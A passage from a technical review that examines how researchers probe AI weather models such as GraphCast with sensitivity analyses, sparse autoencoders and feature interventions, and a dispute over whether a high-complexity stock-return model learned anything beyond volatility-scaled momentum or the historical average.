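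Doyle and Lloveras go further and claim that GraphCast's sensitivities are valid for ten days or more, when physical adjoints no longer work. In their five-day forecast of the storm Pedro in February 2026, the sensitive areas tilted upstream with height, as theory predicts for fast-growing disturbances. That agreement is encouraging, but at ten days there is no physical adjoint to check against, and the missing growth of small errors has had more time to affect the results.

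At the European Centre, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, studied a model that learned directly from observations instead of a reanalysis. For a storm that reached Ireland in November 2022, the satellite measurements that mattered most lay further west for longer forecasts, around the approaching weather systems. GraphDOP's design limits how far information can travel, so some of this locality is built in. But the design alone doesn't explain the pattern, because early in training, under the same kind of limit, the forecast's sensitivities to the measurements were small and unclear, and they became clearly upwind only later. Laloyaux and colleagues compare GraphDOP's inner workings to a physical model's equations of motion, but admit that this is arguably speculation.

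### Dynamics or familiar patterns?

These results could mean that the models have learned atmospheric dynamics (how wind, pressure, heat and moisture affect one another) or that they reproduce patterns that usually occur together or follow one another. The pressure experiment is the best evidence for dynamics, because the networks had to respond to a state with almost no precedent. The missing butterfly effect is the clearest evidence against, but it mainly concerns small scales that the training data leave out. Most plausibly, the models have learned a good deal about large-scale motion and much less about small-scale processes.

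Pangu-Weather may have forecast that the dry storm would decay because the storm lacked the heat that condensing water releases, or because dry air and weak storms occur together in the record. Hakim and Masanam describe what the model has learned about moisture as an association. Researchers could use their method to test the two explanations by adding that heat to the dry storm at every step. A model that had learned the dynamics should then forecast that the storm grows, while a model that relied on the association should still forecast that it weakens.

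The two readings also imply different results for storms stronger than any in the training data. If a model has learned the dynamics, its errors should rise only gradually as storms exceed that range. If it reproduces familiar patterns, the intensity it forecasts should level off near that of the strongest storms it trained on, however favourable the conditions. A model that had learned only the large-scale motion might forecast the storm's track correctly but underestimate its winds.

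Pasquini and colleagues note that AI models often underestimate extremes. The second reading could explain this, but so could blurring, which would make forecasts underestimate even strong storms that are well within the record. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can check whether the underestimate grows sharply at the edge of the record. They can do this without waiting for a record-breaking storm by leaving the strongest past storms out of the training data and then testing the model on them.

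## Weather: internal features of GraphCast

Experiments on a weather model's inputs and outputs may not show whether it has learned dynamics or familiar patterns, so some researchers have started to study the computations inside the model. Much of this work is on GraphCast.

GraphCast first converts the weather at about a million grid points into 512 numbers, or neurons, at each of 40,962 mesh points spread evenly over the globe. Sixteen layers update these numbers in turn, using information from linked mesh points, and a final stage converts the result back into a weather map.

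Interpreting GraphCast's neurons one at a time explains little. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* describes a search of a smaller version of GraphCast for combinations of neurons whose maps resembled weather patterns. Neurons 464 and 360 contributed strongly to a combination that followed large waves in the mid-latitude pressure field. Both also contributed to a combination that followed humidity, and neuron 360 was often very active over most of Africa, so no single label would fit it.

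### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a long list. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained one on GraphCast's eighth layer. For a single mesh point, it computes

v ≈ b + a₁·w₁ + a₂·w₂ + … + a₄₀₉₆·w₄₀₉₆

where v is the point's 512 numbers and b is a constant offset. Each w is a feature, a fixed direction that also consists of 512 numbers, and each a is the activity of that feature at that point. At most 32 of the 4,096 activities can differ from zero. To find them, the autoencoder multiplies v − b by a second learned matrix and keeps the 32 largest results. Training adjusts the features and this matrix until the sum comes as close as possible to v.

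The training data were GraphCast's internal states for every six hours over 40 years, about 2.4 billion lists of 512 numbers. The autoencoder receives no information about storms or seasons. If only a few of the many possible kinds of weather occur at any one place, expressing each list as a sum of a few directions might separate them. Unlike the search for concept vectors in AlphaZero, this method finds thousands of directions at once and doesn't need good and bad examples to compare.

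A close match to v doesn't show that the features are the units GraphCast itself uses. Suppose a state is (3, 3). One autoencoder could write it as 3·(1, 0) + 3·(0, 1) and another as 3·(1, 1), and both would be exact. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover the true features, using artificial states built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their sums reproduced 71% of the variation in the states. The design used on GraphCast recovered 43%, but these were also mainly the common features. It may therefore miss features GraphCast uses for extreme weather, which is rare.

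### Labels and correlations

MacMillan and Ouellette labelled features by looking at when and where they were active. One is active over deserts in the early morning, another is active over rainforests during the day, and a third follows the tropical rain belt.

For cyclones they used a more formal test. They took a dataset in which people had outlined tropical cyclones on weather maps, and checked how well each feature alone could identify the mesh points inside the outlines in 2019–2021. The F1 score for this is

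F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged points that really lie in a cyclone and R is the share of cyclone points that get flagged. A feature that flagged half of the cyclone points, with half of its flags in the wrong place, would score 0.5. The best one, feature 3243, scored 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Only about one point in 10,000 lay in a cyclone, so random flags would score almost zero. The advantage over neurons is smaller for atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. There the best neuron scored 0.30, which was competitive with the features.

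Two other features rise and fall with the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other variables, but they note that they have shown only a correlation. The features might simply respond to polar winter, since ice grows and shrinks with the seasons. According to *GraphCast*, the model's inputs include the time of year, incoming sunlight and latitude. One useful test would be to check whether the Arctic feature is weaker in years with unusually little ice for the season. Even if it were, the feature might be following surface air temperature, which GraphCast does receive.

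The calendar accounts for some of the features. As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights, and it too produced features with daily and seasonal cycles. By eye, the trained model's most active features looked more like weather, while the untrained model's mostly marked particular regions. But they don't report the untrained model's cyclone score, the most important comparison for feature 3243. That score might not be zero, because random weights could pass on some of the information about strong winds and low pressure in the input.

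This control is important because plausible labels are easy to produce. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, labelled features from trained language models and from copies with random weights. In many settings, the labels predicted the features' activity about equally well in both. The random models' features tended to respond to single words, which are simple to describe.

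A label briefly describes the cases where a feature is active. A good correlation shows that the eighth layer contains information about cyclones. Neither the label nor the correlation shows that the eight layers after it use that information.

### Changing the cyclone feature

To find out, MacMillan and Ouellette changed feature 3243 while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in August 2021. At every mesh point they replaced the internal state v with

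v + γ·a·w

where w is the feature, a is its activity at that point and γ sets the size of the change. Everything else in the state stayed the same, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. They tried values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5 and repeated the change at each of the 40 six-hour steps in a ten-day forecast.

Higher values of γ produced stronger storms. At 0.5, the storm grew without limit, probably because the change is proportional to the feature's activity, so a stronger storm received a larger change at the next step. At the other values, the storm kept roughly to its normal path and died out over land. MacMillan and Ouellette report similar responses for every other cyclone they tested.

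They also checked whether the altered storms made physical sense. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward pull of the low pressure should roughly balance the outward forces on the circling air:

g·(∂Z/∂r) = v²/r + f·v

In this equation, v is the speed of the circling wind, r is the distance from the eye, and Z is the height of a pressure surface. As before, g and f stand for gravity and the Earth's rotation. For moderate values of γ, wind and pressure changed together and the balance held.

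This is much better evidence than the F1 score that the feature matters to the forecast, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature represents. MacMillan and Ouellette had worried beforehand that a "hurricane" feature might only detect strong rotation in the air. The experiment doesn't rule that out, because adding rotation would also strengthen a storm. The balance doesn't rule it out either, because GraphCast may bring whatever change it receives into balance, as Pangu-Weather did with the low that had no wind around it. MacMillan and Ouellette mention this possibility.

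Their paper also describes no comparison with other features or with random directions. Korznikov and colleagues show why such comparisons are needed. They tested how precisely people could edit a language model's output by changing features found by autoencoders. Autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72, so an edit can work well even if the feature isn't a natural unit of the model.

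### Five autoencoders for the same layer

If features are natural units, a second autoencoder trained on the same data should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that in language models it often doesn't. In their largest test, two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights shared 30% of their features. The type of autoencoder used on GraphCast was more sensitive to the starting weights than an older type.

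Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, repeated the search for cyclone features with five independently trained autoencoders, all on GraphCast's eighth layer. They used 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, and scored each feature by the overlap between the points where it was active and the area of strong winds. Across the five autoencoders, the best feature's F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. An analyst who had trained only the autoencoder with the smallest lead would have had little reason to single out one feature as the cyclone feature.

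The best feature also had a different number in different autoencoders, but the numbering is arbitrary, so this is weak evidence that the features themselves differ. For example, feature 1710 tracks Arctic ice in MacMillan and Ouellette's list and is the second-best match for cyclones in one of Liu and colleagues' lists. The scores are better evidence of a difference. Liu and colleagues didn't match features between autoencoders, which would have shown how similar the best features' directions are.

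They looked instead for an overall organisation that recurs. To measure how many features share a task, they computed an effective number,

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is one feature's share of the total score. If four features share the task equally, N is 4, and if one does everything, N is 1. In the autoencoder they studied most closely, N was 18.5 for the cyclone's position and 59.5 for the pattern of pressure around it. A smaller group, equivalent to about 4.4 features, accounted for the overlap between the two.

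Liu and colleagues conclude that this partly shared organisation recurs in all five autoencoders, but their test is loose. For each autoencoder, they compared only the four features that best matched position, so N had to lie between 1 and 4. N was 3.1–3.9 for position and 1.2–2.9 for pressure, and the pressure range covers more than half of the possible range. Some overlap is also inevitable, because a cyclone's low pressure is in the same place as the cyclone. Liu and colleagues accept that they can't separate this overlap from the way GraphCast stores information. Running the same analysis on an untrained GraphCast would help separate the two.

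In a more convincing test, Liu and colleagues trained autoencoders on all 16 layers and picked the feature in each layer that best matched the cyclone's current position. From the eighth layer onwards, these features matched the cyclone's position six hours later even better. Choosing features by their match to the current position biased the test against this result, so it is good evidence that the later layers already hold part of the forecast.

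Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, found the same kind of progress without using features. They trained a simple conversion so that GraphCast's final stage could turn the state after each layer into a weather map. The forecast improved layer by layer, with large-scale patterns changing first and finer detail later.

Features can differ between autoencoders without being noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one language model. A typical feature had a close match in about three-quarters of the other autoencoders. The features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, and as a group they occupied much the same region of the internal state every time. Similarly, the two autoencoders in the (3, 3) example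 use different directions to describe the same plane. A feature that reappears in many runs is therefore a better candidate for a unit of the model, and researchers could check whether feature 3243 does.

Liu and colleagues describe their results as "correspondence rather than use". To show that GraphCast relies on a feature, someone has to change that feature and compare the effect with a control.

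### Stronger and weaker storms

Gu and Last did this in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*. They used MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder to change features linked to convection and vorticity (the local rotation of the air), two processes that help a cyclone grow. They left the cyclone feature itself unchanged.

They assigned labels by a fixed rule. For each feature, they measured how far several weather variables departed from normal where the feature was active, and named the feature after the variable that departed most. To see how often this would produce a label by chance, they rotated the feature's map around the globe so it no longer lined up with the weather. On data with no real relation between features and weather, the rule labelled only 2.7% of features. This method is more careful than labelling by eye, but it can only assign labels based on the variables on its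 list. The convection label, for example, is based on unusually strong rising motion.

Gu and Last changed a feature's activity a to

a′ = a + (s − 1)·max(a − a₀, 0)

where a₀ is its normal activity at that place and season when there is no storm, and s is the scaling. A scaling of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the excess due to the storm, and 2 doubles it. They applied this within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position at every step of four-day forecasts for seven cyclones that had intensified rapidly.

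Removing the excess from the convection feature reduced the storms' deepening by a median of 2.5 hPa, and doing the same to the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. Control features that were active about equally often around the world had an effect of less than 0.1 hPa, but inside the storm they were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so there was very little excess to remove. The comparison therefore shows that the effect is specific to features that are active in storms, but not that convection or vorticity is what matters about them. Random directions of equal size would be a stricter control. Gu and Last ran some for a group of three convection features, but the comparison above doesn't include them.

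The true contribution of these features could also be larger than 2.5 or 3.0 hPa, because other features may carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of language models, adds that a model may recompute the missing information from another position.

Gu and Last then amplified the features. GraphCast tends to underestimate how much storms like these strengthen, so forecasting a stronger storm will often be more accurate. With the best scaling for each storm, amplifying convection cut the error in the storm's central pressure by a median of 51%. But they could identify the best scaling only by comparing each forecast with what had happened. When they chose each storm's scaling using the other six storms, as a forecaster would have to, the median error was 7.43 hPa, worse than the 6.40 hPa of the unmodified forecast.

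| Storm | Unmodified error (hPa) | Convection, best scaling for this storm | Convection, scaling chosen from the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 |

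Forecasts for five of the seven storms still improved, but those for Haishen and Haiyan made the storms far too strong. The vorticity feature, with its scaling chosen from the other storms, improved all seven forecasts and reduced the median error to 2.54 hPa.

The improvement from the vorticity feature is weak evidence that GraphCast's error lies in how it handles vorticity, because anything that strengthens storms will improve forecasts that are too weak. Gu and Last say that their method locates the error in specific features, but they tried a simple correction that adds the average error from the other six storms to the forecast pressure, without changing the model. Its median error was 2.28 hPa, slightly lower than with the vorticity feature. They also used the ERA5 reanalysis as the correct answer, although its central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa too high.

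### What a list of physical features leaves out

An auditor who lists all the features with physical labels, including convection, vorticity, cyclones and rain, could still be wrong to conclude that GraphCast forecasts the weather for the right reasons. Gu and Last's remaining experiment shows what such a list can leave out.

GraphCast's mesh starts as 12 points, and repeated subdivision adds the rest. The points from the early rounds keep links to distant parts of the globe. MacMillan and Ouellette had noticed features whose activity follows the mesh's structure instead of the weather. To identify them strictly, Gu and Last rotated the input weather around the globe by up to 270 degrees. A feature that represents storms should move with the storms, but six features stayed at the same mesh points every time.

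Setting one of the grid features to zero raised the global error of two-day forecasts by 19%, or 1.50 metres in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface. Removing a feature with similar coverage to the first and a fixed pattern over land added almost no error. Removing a vorticity feature also had little effect on the global error, though it had a strong effect near storms. Many of the other grid features had smaller effects than the first.

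The grid feature has no meaning in meteorology, yet the forecast depends on it, and its function is unclear. Gu and Last suggest that it might help carry local signals to other regions, but in a preliminary test, removing a grid feature hardly changed the effects of amplifying vorticity. The feature may also simply act as a kind of constant. If it is always active at the same points, later layers may rely on it there, and setting it to zero would disrupt their calculations even if it carried no information about the day's weather. Replacing the feature with its average at each mesh point would test this. If the error still rose, the feature's changes from day to day must matter.

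A list of features can also omit weather that the model represents. MacMillan and Ouellette found no good feature for atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary high-pressure area diverts the usual flow; the best score was 0.1. GraphCast might represent blocking through many features together, or in a form that this autoencoder can't separate. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) compared a standard autoencoder with a more flexible one on another weather model, SONNY. The flexible one used 975 features and the standard one used 566. One of the 975 responded to a European heatwave in June 2019, while the standard autoencoder's closest match was centred over the Middle East. Some of this difference could come from the random starting weights, but either way the list of features depends on the autoencoder that produced it.

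These lists don't cover other parts of GraphCast. The links between mesh points have more than 300,000 internal states of their own, which MacMillan and Ouellette didn't analyse. Beylich and colleagues also found that the stages before and after the 16 layers do a significant part of the forecasting. When the researchers skipped all 16 layers, the output still differed from the input weather.

To reduce the risk of missing something, researchers could remove each of the 4,096 features in turn, rank them by how much the forecast worsens, and only then examine what the important ones represent. With six starting dates, as in Gu and Last's test, this would take about 25,000 two-day forecasts, or less than four days on one chip at GraphCast's speed. The search would still miss features that can substitute for one another.

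## Stock returns: a dispute over what a complex model computes

GraphCast's computation is too large to write out, so researchers study it through features and interventions. An economist has reduced the computation of one well-known model that forecasts the US stock market to a short formula, but researchers still disagree about whether the model learned anything.

The dispute began when Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that simple models "severely understate" how predictable stock returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. The *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2024. Its claim went against a common and long-held belief among traders who use statistical models that overly complicated models pick up too much noise, according to Bloomberg's *AQR’s ‘Hard to Believe’ Study Spurs Clash Over AI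 Use for Quants* (2025).

### Twelve thousand features from 15 predictors

Kelly (2025), in *The Virtue of Complexity*, describes the model in a set of slides. Each month it receives 15 predictors, such as the dividend–price ratio, inflation and the market's own return in the previous month. From these it makes 12,000 features of the form

Sᵢ = sin(ωᵢ·G)

where G is the list of 15 predictors and ωᵢ is a list of 15 random weights. (A feature here is a transformed input, not a direction in a network's internal state.) Training never changes the random weights. It only sets a coefficient for each feature, and the forecast is the sum of the features times their coefficients. With enough random waves of this kind, the sum can approximate almost any smooth relation between the predictors and next month's return.

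The most striking version trains on only 12 months of data, fitting 12,000 coefficients to 12 returns. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit those returns perfectly, and the model uses the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Researchers can also add a penalty that shrinks the coefficients further. The model forecasts one month, then moves its 12-month window forward and is fitted again.

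Kelly argues that a model with far more features than months of data can work, though a statistician's first reaction would be that it can't. In his account, the danger is greatest when there are about as many features as months, because then only one set of coefficients fits perfectly, and those coefficients are usually very large. With far more features, many sets fit perfectly, and the smallest of them has smaller coefficients, which makes the forecasts less extreme. The extra features also approximate the true relation better, so Kelly advises using as many as the computer can handle.

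To test the forecasts, the researchers simulated an investor who each month holds an amount of the market index proportional to the forecast. On US data from 1926 to 2020, the strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio (average return above the safe interest rate, divided by the volatility of that return) of 0.4. Most of the gain was *alpha*, the return that remains after accounting for the strategy's exposure to the market. The alpha had a t-statistic of 2.9, above the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance.

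The strategy also reduced its holdings before recessions. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, quotes the original paper's explanation that the strategy "learns to divest leading up to recessions". On this account, the forecast depends on the economic predictors, and the model learns how to use them from a single year of returns. That would be remarkable, because the dividend–price ratio hardly moves within a year, monthly returns are mostly noise, and economists usually assume that finding a relation between the two takes decades of data.

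### The forecast as a weighted sum of 12 returns

Nagel's derivation starts from the coefficients. Let Z be the table of features for the training window, with 12 rows and 12,000 columns, and let r be the list of 12 returns. The smallest coefficients that fit the returns exactly are Z′(ZZ′)⁻¹r. Multiplying them by today's features z gives the forecast:

forecast = [z′Z′(ZZ′)⁻¹]·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

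where r₁ is the most recent return. The forecast is therefore a weighted average of the last 12 returns, in a loose sense, because the weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1. The bracket that determines the weights contains only features. The part z′Z′ measures how similar today's features are to those of each earlier month, and (ZZ′)⁻¹ corrects for similarities among the earlier months themselves.

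With thousands of random features, the similarity between two months comes very close to

exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between the two months' original predictors. Two identical months score 1, and very different ones score almost 0. The 12,000 features have dropped out of the formula, which now needs only the 15 predictors.

A window of two months is enough to show the effect. Suppose the predictors drift steadily, so that the squared distance between two months grows by 0.25 for each month that separates them. Today's similarity to the previous month is exp(−0.5) = 0.61, and to the month before that it is exp(−1) = 0.37. The two earlier months have a similarity of 0.61 to each other. The weights then have to satisfy

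w₁ + 0.61·w₂ = 0.61

0.61·w₁ + w₂ = 0.37

and the solution is w₁ = 0.61 and w₂ = 0. The older month gets no weight because it resembles today only as far as it resembles the month in between.

In a more volatile period, the squared distance might grow by 1.0 a month. The similarities then fall to 0.14 and 0.02, and the weights to 0.14 and 0. If the latest return was 3%, the model forecasts 1.8% in the calm period and 0.4% in the volatile one, so the investor holds less than a quarter as much. This calculation uses no evidence that good months tend to follow good months, or that volatile periods are bad for shares.

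Unlike the example, the real model first divides each feature by its standard deviation within the window. Nagel has no exact formula for the effect, but found that adding 0.69 times the average similarity to every similarity reproduces it closely. In the example, that adjustment changes the weights to 0.82 and 0.21 in the calm period and to 0.18 and 0.05 in the volatile one. The older month now has some weight, but the pattern is the same. On the real data, the adjusted formula's forecasts had a 0.93 correlation with the model's, and the average weight was highest for the latest month.

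The formula alone doesn't show that the model can't learn. Given decades of data, the same calculation would find earlier periods when the predictors looked as they do today and average the returns that followed, which is a sensible way to forecast. But the window here is only a year. Most of the predictors are *persistent* (each month's value is close to the last), so the closest match to today within that year is nearly always the month before.

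### A rule that needs no training

If this is right, a much simpler rule should do about as well. Nagel proposed

forecast = (0.05/σ²) × (12·r₁ + 11·r₂ + … + 1·r₁₂)/78

where σ² is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the window. The rule is a form of momentum, a bet that recent returns will continue, with smaller bets when the predictors are volatile. The constant 0.05 only sets the overall size of the bets.

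The simple rule's *information ratio* (alpha divided by its own volatility) was 0.39, against 0.26 for the complex model. A simple model can match a complex one's score without computing anything similar, and researchers have seen such a match in seismology. But Nagel also found that the two strategies held very similar positions over time. After he controlled for the simple rule's returns, the complex model's alpha fell by about two-thirds and its t-statistic dropped from 2.4 to 0.9.

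The remaining third could be noise or a small amount of real learning, and waiting for more returns is an impractical way to find out. That third has an annual information ratio of 0.10. Because a t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of years, it would take about 400 years of returns to reach 2.

The simple rule also cut its holdings before recessions, the behaviour that had looked most like economic foresight, although it involves no training. In Nagel's account, this doesn't require foresight, because the predictors become more volatile around those times, which makes the months look less alike and shrinks the bets.

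### Two tests on altered data

Nagel ran two tests that need no future returns. In the first, he applied the same method to altered returns. He added a random shock to each month's actual return, plus −0.2 times each of the previous two months' shocks. In the resulting series, good months tended to precede bad ones. A model that learned from its training data should have stopped betting on momentum, or at least stopped making systematic bets.

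In the second test, he kept the real returns and scrambled the predictors. For each predictor, he estimated how much of its value carries over from month to month and treated the rest as a surprise. He then flipped the sign of each surprise at random and rebuilt the series. A month when inflation jumped might become one when it fell by a similar amount. This removes most of any information the predictors carried about returns, but keeps their persistence and the timing of their calm and volatile periods.

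| Information ratio | Complex model | Similarity formula | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Artificial returns that reverse | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Scrambled predictors | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

On the artificial returns, the complex model kept following a momentum strategy and lost money. The loss had a t-statistic of −1.8, a little short of the usual threshold for significance, but its direction matches the algebra. The weights depend on the predictors, and 14 of the 15 predictors hadn't changed, so this test demonstrates the formula more than it provides independent evidence for it.

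Scrambling the predictors is more informative than the algebra, which doesn't show how much of the profit came from the predictors' actual values. The model earned nearly as much without those values, so very little of the profit seems to have come from them. But Nagel points out that the scrambling preserves the size of each surprise, so a model could still learn that large surprises in the predictors tend to precede poor returns.

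### Kelly and Malamud's reply

Kelly and Malamud replied at length to Nagel and other critics in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (July 2025, revised in November). They maintain that the challenges "ultimately have little bearing" on their theory or findings. No one denies that the forecast is a weighted sum of 12 returns. The dispute is over whether the weights reflect anything the model learned from the predictors.

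Their most direct evidence is their own scrambling test. According to *Virtue of Complexity* (양, 2025), Korean seminar slides summarising the July version, they replaced the predictors with fake ones that were as persistent as the real ones and as closely related to one another, but unrelated to returns. The model's forecasting power disappeared. If persistence alone produced the profits, the fake predictors should have worked as well as the real ones.

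Nagel's response is that the fake predictors were equally volatile throughout, whereas the real ones have calm and turbulent periods. Without those periods, the model can't vary the size of its bets in the way that happened to pay. His scrambled predictors kept them, and the profits survived. Put together, the two tests say more than either does alone:

| Predictors | Direction of monthly surprises | Timing of calm and volatile periods | Profit |
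|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Real | Yes |
| Nagel's scrambled version | Random | Real | Nearly the same |
| Kelly and Malamud's fake version | Random | Removed | Disappears |

The results are consistent with each other if the profit depends on when the predictors are volatile and hardly at all on which way they move. Researchers could complete the comparison with a fourth version that keeps the real direction of every surprise but evens out the sizes of the surprises over time. If the model still made money, it would be using more than volatility.

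On this account, each side is partly right. The real predictors matter, as Kelly and Malamud say, because their volatility helps set the size of the model's bets. But the model would shrink its bets in volatile periods even if doing so had never been profitable in the training data, so it is misleading to say that it learned to do this.

Kelly and Malamud also object to the test with artificial returns. They argue that changing only the returns breaks the link between returns and predictors, so the model can't find it. That would explain why a model stopped making money, but not why it keeps making the same bets and loses, especially since the previous month's return was one of its inputs.

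Kelly and Malamud's objection to the simple rule is stronger. They regard it as a *distillation*, a summary that someone could write only after studying the complex model, as Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*. Nagel himself says that volatility-timed momentum in the market index isn't a well-known pattern. So the complex model may have led researchers to a profitable rule they wouldn't otherwise have tried, much as AlphaZero's games may have shown grandmasters plans they had overlooked.

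But a good distillation also supports Nagel's account of what the model computes. According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud argue that rules based on the predictors' volatility describe the model more accurately than his does. If so, the two sides disagree less about faithfulness than the tone of the debate suggests. The rule has also held up poorly as a discovery about the market, producing no alpha in Guo and colleagues' data for 1975–2020.

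The reply also defends the original model's lack of an *intercept*, a constant that most regressions include so that the forecast can equal the average return when the predictors are uninformative. One critic, Daniel Buncic, found that simple models did better once he added an intercept and averaged the forecasts from different random draws before scoring them. Kelly and Malamud reply, in Yang's summary, that an intercept would let the model follow ordinary momentum, which they wanted to prevent. They add that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model. The point about averaging is fair, but the objection to an intercept is much weaker if Nagel is right that the model follows a kind of momentum anyway.

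### The historical average

Guo and colleagues proved that if the features have no real relation to returns, the best penalty is infinitely large. Such a penalty shrinks every coefficient to zero and leaves only the intercept, so the forecast becomes the average return over the training window. They then compared the complex model with a strategy that bets on the average return over the last 12 months.

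| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market throughout | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Betting on the 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Complex model with an intercept | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Complex model without an intercept | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Same, with features centred | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

(The complex models in the table have no penalty.)

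Since 1975, all of these strategies have done worse than holding the market, and none has produced significant alpha. Nagel likewise found that almost all the gains came before the 1970s. The model has therefore mostly not forecast well for the last half-century, which is useful to know before trying to explain its success.

The last two rows show how a model without an intercept can still follow the average. Persistent predictors barely change over 12 months, so many of the features are almost constant, and their sum can replace the missing intercept. Guo and colleagues removed the constant part by *centring* each feature, which means subtracting its average over the window, and most of the performance disappeared. Kelly and Malamud had defended leaving out the intercept because the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.007. Guo and colleagues answer that the model instead trains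 on returns divided by their recent volatility, which average 0.16, clearly different from zero.

When the complex model includes an intercept, its returns have a correlation of 0.86 with those from betting on the average. Controlling for that strategy cuts the t-statistic of the model's alpha from 3.2 to 1.5. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found an even closer match for a heavily penalised model, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.975 with the 12-month average.

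The match is much looser for the original model, which has no intercept. The correlation is 0.38, and the t-statistic falls from 3.0 to 1.9. On these numbers, the historical average accounts for only part of the original model's market timing, although Guo and colleagues attribute the timing to it. Nagel's rule, which favours recent months and adjusts for volatility, seems to describe that model better, although the two papers treat returns slightly differently. Testing whether a simple strategy absorbs the alpha can't identify what a model computes, because several different strategies may pass, so Nagel's derivation is better evidence of what the model computes.

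Guo and colleagues also ran a scrambling test. For each forecast, they replaced the features with those from a randomly chosen stretch of the record and kept the real returns. Over 100 repetitions, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.43, the same as with the real predictors, and the real predictors gave less accurate forecasts than any of the random sets. This test used the version with an intercept and chose the penalty by testing different values on past data. In 48% of months, it chose the largest penalty available, which makes the model almost identical to the historical average. So the real predictors added nothing to that version, but the test isn't direct evidence about the original version.

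### Could 12 months be enough?

Nagel also calculated the best such a model could do. He assumed that returns depend on 12,000 predictors and that the model has all of them. With 12 months of training data and a realistic amount of noise, the annual Sharpe ratio would be about 0.02. Even with no noise, it would be only 0.10, compared with the 0.3 or more that the original researchers found. The ratio would be low even without noise because 12 months of data can reveal the effects of only 12 combinations of the 12,000 predictors.

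That calculation assumes that the predictors are unrelated and that the signal is spread evenly among them. Kelly and Malamud's best theoretical argument is that real data don't meet these assumptions. According to Kilic's *Virtue or Mirage?* (2026), they distinguish a model's nominal complexity, the number of features per observation, from its effective complexity, and argue that the strength and structure of the signal determine whether adding features helps. The 12,000 features all come from the same 15 predictors, so many of them move together. If returns depend mainly on a few combinations that vary a lot, 12 months of data could reveal more than Nagel's figures imply.

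*Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, October 2026) supports the general point with new theory. If the true signal is spread evenly in all directions, a random feature model can never have smaller forecast errors than a forecast that is always zero. If the signal is suitably structured, the model can beat the zero forecast, but only with a large enough penalty, and a weaker signal requires a larger penalty. Below a certain penalty, the model does worse than the zero forecast however strong the signal is. If the relation between predictors and returns changes over time, the signal has to be even stronger.

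This weakens the case for the version of the model with no penalty, although Laguerre's theory is about forecast errors, and Kelly stresses that profits can rise with complexity even where accuracy falls. Laguerre doesn't reject all complex models, and used the theory to set a minimum penalty for forecasting US stock returns. The resulting portfolios did substantially better than a strategy that bets on short-term reversals. That strategy may be easier to beat than the historical average, because returns tended to continue in the same direction for much of the record.

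Researchers can measure whether the signal has the right structure, and Kilic did so for exchange rates. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou had reported in *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* that larger models did better in every kind of asset they studied, including currencies. Kilic tested eight currencies against the dollar, using 12,000 features built from standard economic predictors. The average signal per feature was indistinguishable from zero. Whatever the penalty, the model did not beat a forecast of no change in the exchange rate, on average across the currencies. One of its trading strategies had a Sharpe ratio of nearly 0.40 with a 10-year training window, but the profit collapsed once Kilic included an intercept.

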